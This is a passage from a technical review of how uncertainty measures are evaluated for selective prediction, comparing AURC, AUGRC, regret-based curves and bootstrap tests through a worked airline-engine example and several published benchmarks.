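Researchers often use these curves to compare measures of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues call this practice "somewhat questionable" because it tests the measures on a task they weren't designed for. Hüllermeier is an author of both papers they cite as examples of the practice.

Suppose the airline has two types of engine. It has flown the old type for decades, so the model predicts the mean lifetime of these engines exactly, but their individual lifetimes vary widely. Lifetimes vary less for the new type, but the model has data on few of these engines, so its predictions of their mean lifetime are somewhat off.

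| Engine type | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| New | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the model may answer for only one type, the best choice for selective prediction is the new one, which has the lower expected loss, but a perfect epistemic measure selects the old one. With equally many engines of each type and only these two coverages, the epistemic measure has an AURC of $(4 + 3.5)/2 = 3.75$. The best possible value is 3.25 and a random order gets 3.5, so the normalised AURC is 2, twice as far from the best order as random. A measure of the noise alone puts the two types in the best order and gets a normalised AURC of 0. Using this curve to compare the two as measures of epistemic uncertainty would therefore favour the one that contains no information about it.

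The results on real data also vary between datasets. Under all three task losses in the experiments above, the matched aleatoric measure beats the matched epistemic one on CoverType but loses to it on Poker Hand. The data may not be the only cause, because the forests' trees were at most 5 levels deep on CoverType and at most 20 on Poker Hand.

### Scoring a measure by regret

A fairer test of an epistemic measure would score it against regret, the epistemic part of the loss. Regret is the amount by which a predictor's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) proposes a system that minimises expected regret rather than expected loss, and abstains when the expected regret at an input exceeds a set threshold.

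Whether the airline should care about risk or regret depends on what the inspector can do. If an inspector opens the engine and determines its remaining life at a fixed price, the airline should compare that price with the whole expected loss, including noise. But if the inspector is an experienced engineer who looks at the same sensor readings and predicts $f^*(x)$, the airline loses $A(x)$ to noise whoever makes the prediction. Deferring then saves only $E(x)$, so the airline should defer when $E(x)$ exceeds the engineer's fee, and sending the old engines to the engineer would waste money.

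Paplhám and colleagues turn regret into a test. Selective regret is the mean regret on the answered inputs,

$$\text{selective regret} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[E(X)\, g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]},$$

and the regret-coverage curve plots it against coverage as the threshold moves. They normalise the area under this curve as they do AURC. The exchange argument works here too, with regret in place of loss, so the best order is by $E(x)$. In the two-engine example the scores trade places. The perfect epistemic measure gets 0, and the measure that orders by total uncertainty gets 2.

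An airline may want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues ask which inputs a system should answer if it wants the highest coverage while keeping the selective risk below one limit and the selective regret below another. They prove that the best score is always a weighted sum of the two components,

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The proof treats each limit as a budget with a price. Answering an input uses $A(x) + E(x)$ of the risk budget, at a price $\nu_r$, and $E(x)$ of the regret budget, at a price $\nu_\gamma$. In return, coverage goes up. Answering is worthwhile when

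$$\nu_r\,A(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)\,E(x) < 1.$$

Dividing by the sum of the two weights gives the formula, with $\lambda = (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)/(2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)$. This version sums risk and regret over the answered inputs and divides by the total number of inputs. Paplhám and colleagues then extend it to the selective versions of risk and regret. They also assume that the weighted sum varies continuously across inputs, because ties would again require accepting some inputs at random.

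If the regret limit doesn't bind, $\nu_\gamma = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, so cases are ordered by total uncertainty. If only the regret limit binds, $\lambda = 1$ and they are ordered by epistemic uncertainty alone. The epistemic part never gets less weight than the noise, because regret is part of the risk and so counts toward both limits. In the engine example, it is better to answer for the new type when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and for the old type when it is above 0.6.

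Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem, with a known true curve and known noise, to see how much the two orders can differ. The curve oscillates quickly on the left, where there is little noise, and slowly on the right, where there is a lot. They fitted a model to 50 points and rejected the 20% of inputs with the highest true expected loss and, separately, the 20% with the highest true regret. The first criterion removed the noisy region, and the second removed the places where the model was wrong. The two sets shared about 41% of their inputs (an intersection over union of 0.26), whereas two random sets of that size would share about 20%.

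### The benchmark with repeated labels

On real data, Paplhám and colleagues computed the regret from the same kind of repeated human labels that they used for normalised AURC. The images came from three sources:

- CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images
- eight image collections from a suite called DCIC, in fields such as microscopy, plankton and tree species
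- APPA-REAL, in which people guessed the ages of faces in photographs

They compared fourteen methods, including ensembles, networks with random units switched off, and networks that output a distribution over class probabilities. Each method produced its own predictions and epistemic score, and they evaluated the same trained networks on both selective prediction and the regret task. They ran everything with three random seeds, or five on APPA-REAL. The main loss for classification was log loss.

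They also included two other popular tests of epistemic uncertainty. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a measure is higher on inputs from a different data set. Its ideal score is the ratio of the two input densities, which doesn't depend on the predictions. Active learning checks whether a measure picks useful examples to label next, and the ideal score for a single label is how much the retrained model is expected to improve over all inputs. Neither ideal score is the regret at an input.

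The rankings of the methods differed accordingly. Paplhám and colleagues compared them using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10H, the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the rankings for both active learning and detecting similar foreign images, and 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very different ones. Some pairs of methods swapped top and bottom places between tests. Chance in training doesn't explain these differences, since the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93.

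Selective prediction agreed with the regret task much better. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. SNGP, a method that needs only one pass through the network, moved the most, from third on regret to sixth on selective prediction. Paplhám and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data and the predictors, which would make it weaker support for ranking epistemic measures by risk-coverage curves than it seems. On DCIC and APPA-REAL, they trained the networks twice, once with a single label per image and once with the full spread of labels. The table gives the relevant quantities.

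| Data | Training labels | Regret as a share of expected loss | Correlation of expected loss and regret across inputs | Correlation of the two rankings of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | One per image | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, median | One per image | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| DCIC, median | Full spread | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Treeversity#6 | One per image | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6 | Full spread | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
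| APPA-REAL | One per image | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| APPA-REAL | Full spread | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

(The DCIC medians leave out three collections on which the regret ranking was not stable from one seed to the next.)

On CIFAR-10H, most of the expected loss is regret, and the two order the images almost identically, so a score that is good for one will also be good for the other. On Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC collections, the rankings of the methods by expected loss and by regret had a correlation of 0.98 when the networks were trained with one label per image. When the networks learned from the full spread of labels, their predictions came closer to the truth, noise made up most of the remaining loss, and the correlation fell to 0.25. The regret rankings from two seeds still had a correlation of 0.82, so instability alone doesn't explain the drop. This is only one collection, though,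 and a weaker correlation between expected loss and regret doesn't always make the rankings differ. On another collection, Pig, that correlation was only 0.50 across inputs, yet the rankings of the methods still had a correlation of 0.81.

The age data are the closest the benchmark comes to regression. The networks output a probability for each age from 0 to 100, and Paplhám and colleagues scored them by absolute error on 1,978 test faces. About two thirds of the expected loss was noise, and the correlation between the noise and the regret across faces was only about 0.1. Even so, the two tests ranked the methods almost alike, at 0.90 and 0.92. The tests can still have different ideal scores, because a method can beat its rivals on both and be far from the best order on each. It's unclear how far the result carries over to engines, because the "noise" in these data is disagreement between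 people about how old someone looks.

The regret scores also depend on the loss. Suppose a picture is 90% likely to be a cat and the model puts the probability at 55%. The regret is 0.29 under the log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss, but zero under the zero-one loss, because the model still predicts the more likely class. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under different losses correlated with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44, which is lower than the agreement between selective prediction and the regret task under the log loss.

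This regret includes every shortfall from the best possible prediction, even those caused by a model too simple for the task or by training that stopped too soon, and more data would not remove all of them. Computing it also requires repeated labels. An engine wears out once, so the airline could compute a regret-coverage curve only in a simulation.

### Where an epistemic measure may still do well

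A defender of the usual practice could reply that the two-engine example is contrived. If the noise is about the same everywhere, or if noise and model error rise together, ordering by epistemic uncertainty will be nearly right.

The part about constant noise is correct, and we can say how constant the noise must be. Suppose the engines' noise variances lie within a range of width $w$. At any coverage, a perfect epistemic measure selects the engines with the lowest mean epistemic uncertainty, and their mean noise variance is at most $w$ above that of the best selection. The measure's selective risk and AURC are therefore each at most $w$ above the best possible. If the variances run from 390 to 410 squared flights, that difference is at most 20 squared flights. With exactly constant noise, the risk-coverage curve is the regret-coverage curve moved up by a constant, so the test measures how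 well a score tracks regret.

The test may need a lot of data to detect a good epistemic measure. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 400, and a perfect epistemic measure divides the fleet into two halves, one with an epistemic uncertainty of 0 and the other with 50. A single squared error from the first half has a standard deviation of about 566, so the airline would need more than 1,000 engines in each half for the difference of 50 in mean squared error to be twice its standard error. With fewer engines, a perfect measure could easily look useless.

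The other part of the reply, that noise and model error rise together, also holds on some data. On CIFAR-10H, for example, the correlation between the true components is 0.87. If both components rank the inputs in the same order, so does every weighted sum of them, and an epistemic measure is as good as any for deciding when to abstain. But the test then can't show that a measure is epistemic, because a measure of pure noise would do equally well. The results are consistent with this. Each of the fourteen methods also supplies an aleatoric score, and for thirteen of them this score predicted the model's own mistakes better than the epistemic score did, judging by their regret-coverage curves. For the ensemble of separately trained networks, the normalised areas were 0.450 for the aleatoric score and 0.478 for the epistemic one.

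Researchers disagree about how to interpret such overlap. An earlier benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates and took this as a sign that the methods fail to separate them. Paplhám and colleagues object that the estimates should be correlated if the true components are. They therefore measured how close each method could get to the best trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret on Pig and Treeversity#6, the two collections where expected loss and regret clearly differ. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random, the median method scored 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6, even with the best weighted sum of its two estimates. These scores were only 4% and 9% better than those from the best single estimate. The objection is fair, but the methods still separate the components poorly on the collections where separating them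 would matter.

The reply also assumes that the relation between noise and model error will last. If the airline trains on ten times as many engines, the epistemic part shrinks and the noise stays the same. The order of the expected losses then depends mostly on the noise, as it did on Treeversity#6 when the networks got better labels. An epistemic measure that did well with the old model may do badly with the new one, even if it has become a more accurate measure of what the model doesn't know.

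## How much does the choice of summary number change the ranking?

In the five-engine example, Q has the better AURC (1.917 against 2.433) and P has the better AUGRC (1.36 against 1.48). Both comparisons use the same engines, losses and orderings, and differ only in how they weight each loss.

### How much a confident error counts

The loss in position $i$ has the weight $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$ in AURC, because selective risk divides by the number of answered inputs, $k$. Generalised risk divides by $n$ however many inputs the model answers. The loss therefore adds the same amount, $\ell_{(i)}/n$, to $n-i+1$ of the $n$ points on the curve, and its weight in AUGRC is

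$$\frac{n-i+1}{n^2}.$$

The table gives both weights for five inputs, multiplied by five to make them easier to read.

| Position | AURC weight | AUGRC weight | Squared error, P | Squared error, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 2.283 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.283 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 9 | 4 |

P's main mistake is ranking a squared error of 4 first, and Q's is ranking a squared error of 9 third. These errors contribute 9.1 and 7.1 under the AURC weights, so P's mistake is worse, but 4 and 5.4 under the AUGRC weights, so Q's is worse.

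The difference between how AURC and AUGRC weight errors grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 inputs, an error on the most certain input counts as much as 14 errors in the middle of the ordering under AURC, and as much as two under AUGRC.

In 2023, before AUGRC had its name, Franc and colleagues used its weights in a score they offered as an easier-to-optimise approximation to AURC. They claimed that twice this score is never below AURC. Zhou and colleagues found a counterexample with five inputs, where only the most certain input has a loss. That input's weight is 2.283 in AURC, but twice its weight in the score is only 2. In their experiments, the score was usually below AURC and twice the score was usually above it, and larger samples did not close the gap. AUGRC is therefore a different quantity from AURC rather than an estimate of it.

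### What the two rankings mean for a user

At any single coverage, generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so the two risks rank P and Q the same way at every coverage. The rankings differ only after averaging, because AUGRC gives the selective risk at 80% coverage four times as much weight as the selective risk at 20%. AUGRC therefore gives more weight to 60% and 80% coverage, where P is better, than to 20% and 40%, where Q is better.

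AURC suits someone who wants the predictions the airline acts on to have a low typical error, even when the model answers rarely. AUGRC suits someone who cares about the total error across the whole fleet. If the model answers for only 20% of the engines, a high error rate among those few predictions adds less to that total.

Two area metrics can rank a pair of uncertainty measures differently only if the measures' curves cross. If one curve is lower at every coverage, any average with positive weights is lower too, so a plot of the two curves shows whether the choice of area could change the ranking.

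### The argument for AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and argued that AURC is a poor basis for comparing methods. Selective risk, the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the model answered, is useful once someone has fixed a threshold. Before that, they argue, the relevant quantity is generalised risk, the chance that the model answers an input and gets it wrong.

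They set five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ordering.
- It should improve when either of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge an ordering by the number of swaps that separate it from the best one.
- It should work with any uncertainty measure.
- It should work with any loss.

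By their analysis AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC all fail the requirements about improvement and swaps, and AUGRC meets all five. Their main evidence is a formula for zero-one loss:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy, and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.5 for a random measure and 1 for a perfect one. With an accuracy of 90%, AUGRC is 0.05 for a random measure, 0.023 if $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.8, and 0.005 for a perfect measure. AUGRC is also the probability that, for two inputs drawn at random, the model's prediction for the first is wrong and has a lower uncertainty than its prediction for the second.

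The formula shows that AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or $\text{AUROC}_f$ rises, but AURC doesn't always fall. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a network with an extra output for abstaining to one run repeatedly with random units switched off. The first network was more accurate and had the higher $\text{AUROC}_f$, but its AURC was worse. They trace this to a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Four of the network's 446 errors produced the peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to about 27% coverage.

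This shows that AURC can worsen when $\text{AUROC}_f$ improves, which is a flaw only if $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the right measure of an ordering. $\text{AUROC}_f$ counts every pair of a wrong and a correct prediction equally. Someone who thinks errors among the most certain inputs are worse will not accept $\text{AUROC}_f$ as the right measure, so they will not mind that AURC departs from it.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, using both areas. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set (samples of the same size, drawn with replacement) and ordered the scores by their average rank. The top three changed with the choice of area on five of the six data sets.

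The rankings changed less on the original test sets. On all six, the score ranked first under AURC was also first or tied for first under AUGRC. Larger changes occurred lower in the rankings, some of them because training settings were also chosen separately for each metric. On BREEDS, a set of photographs in broad categories, the entropy of the reserving network moved from seventh under AURC to second under AUGRC, but only from first to second when both metrics used the same settings. On CIFAR-10, however, the reservation score moved from eighth to third even with the same settings. The choice of metric therefore made little difference to which score came first in this benchmark, but it could reverse the result when a paper compares its method with a particular rival.

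### What carries over to squared error

The formula for AUGRC, its interpretation as a probability, its upper limit of ½ and its link to $\text{AUROC}_f$ all require zero-one loss. Under this loss, if two uncertainty measures are applied to the same classifier, the accuracy in the formula is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as $\text{AUROC}_f$ does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies abstention on rare diseases, confirmed this on its own data to within 0.00001 and concluded that AUGRC could not serve as an independent check there.

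The rank weights are the same for any loss. Swapping two neighbouring inputs in the ordering changes AUGRC by the difference between their losses divided by $n^2$, wherever they are. In AURC the divisor for positions $j$ and $j+1$ is $jn$, so for the same difference in loss, a swap at the top changes the score far more than one at the bottom. With zero-one loss, AUGRC therefore counts the swaps needed to put every error last. With squared error, it weights each swap by the difference between the two losses, so it is no longer a simple count. For one predictor, AUGRC still ranks measures by the correlation between an input's position and its loss. The score is in squared flights, can be as high as the mean loss, and is about half the mean loss for a random ordering.

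Squared error also increases the effect of confident mistakes, because a single loss can be very large. Suppose the airline tests 1,000 engines with a typical squared error of 400, and an uninformative measure ranks first, as most certain, an engine whose prediction is off by 200 flights. That engine's squared error of 40,000 adds about 300 to an AURC of about 400, and 40 to an AUGRC of about 200. If the engine were in the middle of the ordering, it would add 28 to the AURC and 20 to the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues expected losses with more varied values to aggravate the problem with AURC, but they tested only zero-one loss, so it is an open question how often the rankings change in regression.

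Zero-one loss has the opposite weakness, since it treats all errors as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), a language-model benchmark in which some errors are worse than others, proves that swapping a minor error with a serious one in the confidence ranking leaves AURC unchanged. The proof covers any score that depends only on the positions of the errors, including AUGRC.

### The case for keeping AURC

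AURC is still widely used. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary, and *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, study malware detectors for Android that pass doubtful apps to analysts. If a detector is wrong about an app but very certain, the app never reaches an analyst, even when the operator rejects more apps. They therefore want a score that penalises these errors most, and they point out that two uncertainty measures with the same $\text{AUROC}_f$ can differ in how many they make. They considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC. The two scores gave similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

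The argument is sound for a system that will answer only its most certain inputs, but it fits Herzog and colleagues' own setting less well. Their simulated analysts take 400 apps a month, on average 11.7% of arrivals, so the detector should answer about 88%. At that coverage, an error at the top of the ordering does the same harm as one in the middle, because the detector answers both. They do report separate scores at the monthly quota, which are closer to what an operator needs.

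### Restricted ranges and crossing curves

If the airline knows that it will always answer for at least 60% of its engines, the benchmark can average over that range only. Traub and colleagues suggest such a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. For P and Q, the partial areas from 60% to 100% are:

| Area from 60% to 100% coverage | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean selective risk | 2.056 | 3.028 |
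| Mean generalised risk | 1.733 | 2.400 |

P now wins on both partial areas. The model gives an answer for the first three engines at every coverage in this range, so all three get the same weight, and P is no longer penalized heavily for putting d first. On a large test set, when only coverages above 50% are included, an input in the top half counts 2.4 times as much as one at the 75% mark in the partial AURC, and twice as much in the partial AUGRC. Most of the difference between the two full areas comes from coverages that such a user would never choose. The user should fix the range before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards often makes it possible to choose which measure wins.

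Whole-curve areas can mislead when curves cross near the operating point. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which compares ways to defer doubtful classifications, reports an experiment in which a policy had a low area because it did well at 50% to 70% coverage, but was worse at 80%. Yet the paper also calls a policy with a low area "consistently safe regardless of the chosen coverage threshold". In a test of linking names in text to database entries, *One Score, Two Decisions* found that one score did better over the whole curve, while the other led by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although both gaps could have been due to chance. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests confidence scores for image classifiers, reports the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC, so readers can check the point they care about.

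### Ties and other conventions

Suppose Q gave the same score to engines a, b and e, whose squared errors are 0, 1 and 9. Q's AURC would then range from 1.917 to 4.617, and its AUGRC from 1.48 to 2.2, depending on the order in which the three engines enter the curve. P's AURC is 2.433, so the order of the rows in a file could determine which measure ranks higher on AURC.

*ShiftGuard* and Herzog and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all orders within a tied group, which amounts to giving each member the group's mean loss. Q would then have an AURC of 3.15. It is also better to prevent artificial ties, which can arise when probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1. This ties the most certain inputs, where AURC is most sensitive. Herzog and colleagues therefore compute their neural networks' uncertainty from the raw outputs whenever these are available.

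The numerical method matters less, but it can still shift a score. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points of the generalised risk curve with straight lines before computing the area, which lowers AUGRC by the mean loss divided by $2n$. This lowers the scores of P and Q by 0.3 each, so their ranking doesn't change. Two different predictors have different mean losses, so their scores shift by different amounts, which can change their ranking.

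Pooling is another source of differences. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trains five models on different parts of its data and notes that the area of one pooled curve can differ appreciably from the mean of the five separate areas. Each model scales its confidences differently, so pooling mixes scores that are not comparable.

### Why the left end of the curve is uncertain

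An airline with a very strict limit on selective risk will have to accept low coverage, where the curve is computed from few engines. With 1,000 test engines, the point at 2% coverage is the average of 20 squared errors. If the errors are Gaussian with equal variance, the standard error of that average is 32% of its value, compared with 6% for the point at 60% coverage.

The same problem is more obvious in classification. A classifier that makes no mistakes on its 20 most certain inputs could still have a true error rate of up to 14% on such inputs, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 such inputs without a mistake, which at 2% coverage means a test set of about 150,000.

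The most certain inputs have the largest weights in AURC. If the uncertainty measure is uninformative and losses are equally variable across inputs, the weights imply that the most certain tenth of inputs causes about 60% of AURC's sampling variance and 27% of AUGRC's. Under the same assumptions, AURC's relative standard error is 1.41 times that of the mean loss, and AUGRC's is 1.15 times. A good measure ranks inputs with smaller and less variable losses as most certain, so its AURC varies less than this.

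A second error arises because an input's position in the test set only estimates its position among all inputs the model could receive. Zhou and colleagues show that the resulting error in the AURC weights is largest at the confident end. With 1,000 inputs, their approximation gives a typical error of 0.03 in the middle of the ordering, where the true weight is 0.69, and about 0.7 for an input more certain than 99.9% of the others, where the true weight is 6.9. On average, the most certain inputs get slightly too little weight, which causes AURC's small-sample bias.

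They also prove that the estimate converges to the true AURC at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs shrinks this rate by a factor of 2.7, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary average. The proof assumes that the square of the loss has a finite mean. For squared error, this requires the fourth power of the prediction error to have a finite mean, so the guarantee may fail if a few engines have extremely large errors. In their experiments, all on classification, the areas varied more between samples with log loss than with zero-one loss.

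### How the regression scores compare

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues measured how AUSE and three other regression scores behave as the test set grows. The others were:

- the calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies
- the logarithmic score
- the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and absolute error

They computed each score on samples of 8 to 65,536 points from the artificial data set whose noise varies with the input. All four scores settled by about 1,000 points, and none showed a meaningful bias above 64 points. Calibration error was the most stable, followed in order by AUSE, the logarithmic score and the Spearman correlation.

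This result comes from one data set with Gaussian noise and one model, an ensemble. They expect scores to settle about as quickly elsewhere, but data with rare, very large errors would probably need more points. Even a score that has settled can be too imprecise to distinguish two similar measures.

They advise against the Spearman correlation because it was near zero on all their artificial data, but that evidence is doubtful. On the data with two branches, the ensemble's AUSE was 0.007, so the ensemble ordered the inputs almost exactly by their errors. Since those errors varied widely, the Spearman correlation should be close to 1, but they report −0.04. The near-zero values may come from a mistake in the calculation rather than a flaw in the measure.

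In one experiment, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues left a gap in the training data, and the ensemble and the energy-based model learned distributions that looked much alike. The ensemble had an AUSE of 0.60 and the energy-based model 1.39. The average AUSE of a random ordering is always below 1, so the energy-based model ordered the inputs worse than chance. The researchers question whether a score that more than doubles between such similar models is stable, but here the higher score reflects a serious fault in the ordering. The other scores could not show this fault, because the ensemble had the better calibration error and the energy-based model had the better logarithmic score.

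Dividing by the mean error can also change a ranking. In one test on stereo images, a model estimated how far each pixel shifts between the left and right cameras. As the noise added to the images increased, the mean error rose from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels, while AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099. Multiplying each AUSE by its mean error gives the gap to the oracle in pixels, which grew from about 0.16 to 0.54 even though it shrank relative to the mean error.

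### Putting an interval on a difference

A benchmark that reports an AURC of 2.0 for one measure and 2.1 for another should also say whether the gap could be chance. A paired bootstrap does this for any of the scores:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from the test set with replacement.
2. Compute the score of both measures on this same sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
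4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, that is evidence that one measure is better. Step 2 must use the same sample for both measures. When the measures share a predictor, they also share its losses, so a sample with many hard engines raises both areas. Most of this shared variation cancels when one area is subtracted from the other. Separate intervals for the two areas still include it, so they can overlap even when one measure is clearly better.

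Kuboyama shows the same effect when only part of the test set is labelled and the question is whether the remaining labels could change the winner. An unlabelled input that has the same weight for both candidates cannot affect the difference between them, but it widens each candidate's separate interval. On six tabular data sets, a test based on separate intervals needed more than 99% of the labels on average to identify the winner by AUGRC, while a test on the difference needed 78% to 92%. For ten pretrained image classifiers with three confidence scores each, the difference test needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. The standard is demanding because the winner must stay the same whatever the missing labels are, but the results show that a small labelled sample rarely settles such a choice with certainty.

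The five-engine example would fail any of these tests because each ranking depends on a single engine. P is better on both areas if engine d is removed, and Q is better on both if engine e is removed.

Significance tests on bootstrap samples can overstate how stable a ranking is. Traub and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether paired differences tend to favour one side, to the ranks from their 500 samples and concluded that both rankings were stable. But the test assumes independent observations, and all 500 samples come from one test set. If one score beats another in 60% of the samples, the difference will usually be significant even though the 95% range of the differences includes zero. Almost any difference becomes significant if enough samples are drawn, although resampling adds no new data.

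The bootstrap also accounts only for variation from the choice of test inputs. If the airline recorded each engine many times, it should resample whole engines, because readings from the same engine are not independent. If the claim is about a training method rather than one trained model, the interval should include the variation between training runs.

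## How do the predictor, the labels and the data change the ranking?

When two uncertainty measures come with different predictors, the better predictor can win an abstention test for a measure that orders its errors badly.

### A better predictor can hide a worse ordering

Suppose the airline still has an old model whose errors are twice as large as the new model's on every engine, so its squared errors are 0, 4, 4, 16 and 36. The old model's uncertainty measure sorts the engines perfectly, while the new model uses measure P, which puts the second-worst prediction first.

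| | Old model, perfect ordering | New model, measure P |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors, most certain first | 0, 4, 4, 16, 36 | 4, 0, 1, 1, 9 |
| Mean loss | 12 | 3 |
| AURC | 4.533 | 2.433 |
| AUGRC | 3.84 | 1.36 |
| Normalised AURC | 0 | 0.696 |

The new model does better on both raw areas. Even a random ordering of its predictions would have an AURC of 3, compared with the old model's 4.533. Such reversals happen easily with squared loss, because doubling the errors quadruples the area. Even if the old model's errors were only 50% larger than the new model's, its perfect ordering would still have a larger area than P.

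Under zero-one loss, a perfect ordering can make up for a large difference in accuracy. By the approximation from Geifman and colleagues, a classifier that is wrong 41% of the time but ranks all its mistakes last has about the same AURC as one that is wrong 10% of the time and ranks at random. No real uncertainty measure comes close to a perfect ordering, so accuracy still has a large effect on AURC.

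The clearest way to compare uncertainty measures is to apply them all to the same predictor, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did in 2017. The airline can then see which measure to use with the model it already has, though the answer may not hold for another model. Some methods can't be compared this way because they train the predictor and the rejection rule together. An ensemble also changes the predictor, since it averages several networks. A researcher can still separate the ensemble's effect on the predictions from its effect on the uncertainty estimates by ranking its average predictions with several measures, including a simple one.

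Normalised AURC measures how well each method's uncertainty measure ranks the errors of that method's own predictor, but the score still depends partly on the predictor. If the airline improves its model until the only remaining error is noise of constant size, no measure can beat a random ordering on average. The normalised AURC then rises to about 1, the airline's worst score, even though the model is the best it has had.

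If the airline just wants to know which system to buy, the predictor's quality should count, and the right comparison is the selective risk at the coverage the airline needs. Readers can learn little about the uncertainty measure from that comparison unless the report also gives the loss at full coverage.

### Where the gap to the ideal curve comes from

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the shortfall of a selective classifier into parts. They start from the gap at each coverage $c$,

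$$\Delta(c) = \text{oracle accuracy at } c - \text{selective accuracy at } c.$$

If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ beyond it. The area under the gap is the excess AURC. Five things can contribute to the gap:

- Bayes noise: the input does not determine the label, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.
- Approximation error: the model is too limited and gets inputs wrong that the best classifier would get right.
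- Ranking error: the measure accepts some inputs on which the model is less likely to be right than on others it rejects.
- Statistical noise: the test set is finite. This term shrinks with the square root of its size.
- Remaining slack: training stopped short of the best fit, or the test data differ from the training data.

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time overall and 93% of the time at 60% coverage. The oracle would be right every time at that coverage, so the gap is 7 percentage points. If the system instead accepted the 60% of inputs on which the classifier is most likely to be right, its accuracy would be 96%, and the best possible classifier would reach 98% on those inputs. Of the 7 points, 2 come from noise, 2 from approximation error and 3 from ranking error. A better uncertainty measure could recover only the 3 points from ranking error.

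The parts add up exactly here because the example measures noise and approximation error on the inputs that the best ordering would accept. Rabanser and Papernot measure them on the inputs that the system actually accepts, so their measurements already include the effect of a bad ordering before they add the ranking error. Their published formula for approximation error is also flawed because it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the probability of class 1. It therefore gives zero whenever the model predicts class 1, even where class 0 is far more likely. It should compare that chance with the accuracy of the best possible classifier. The list of causes is still useful, but the published bound should not be used as an exact breakdown.

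Their experiments varied one cause at a time. On an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, a more flexible model brought the curve closer to the oracle, and more noise moved it further away. Larger networks also came closer to the oracle on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on photographs of cars. To study noise in real images, they selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images on which human labellers disagreed most, and found lower curves where labellers disagreed more. This comparison does not isolate noise, because images that confuse people tend to confuse networks too.

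Rabanser and Papernot also compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how extreme a network's probabilities are, improved calibration but left excess AURC almost unchanged because it barely reorders the inputs. A method that revises doubtful labels during training reduced excess AURC slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. They attribute the ensemble's improvement to its reordering of the inputs. But an ensemble usually also makes better predictions, and excess AURC is sensitive to the error rate, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ordering.

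A researcher can check how well a model's confidence ranks its predictions without knowing the true probabilities. To do this, the researcher trains a second model to predict where the first one will be wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. If it doesn't, either the ranking is already good or the second model is too weak to find the problem.

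The analysis assumes zero-one loss. For squared error, expected loss splits into $A(x)$, which gives the noise part, and $E(x)$, which gives the model-error part. The ranking part is the extra selective risk compared with ordering inputs by $A(x) + E(x)$.

### Eighteen methods on 44 data sets

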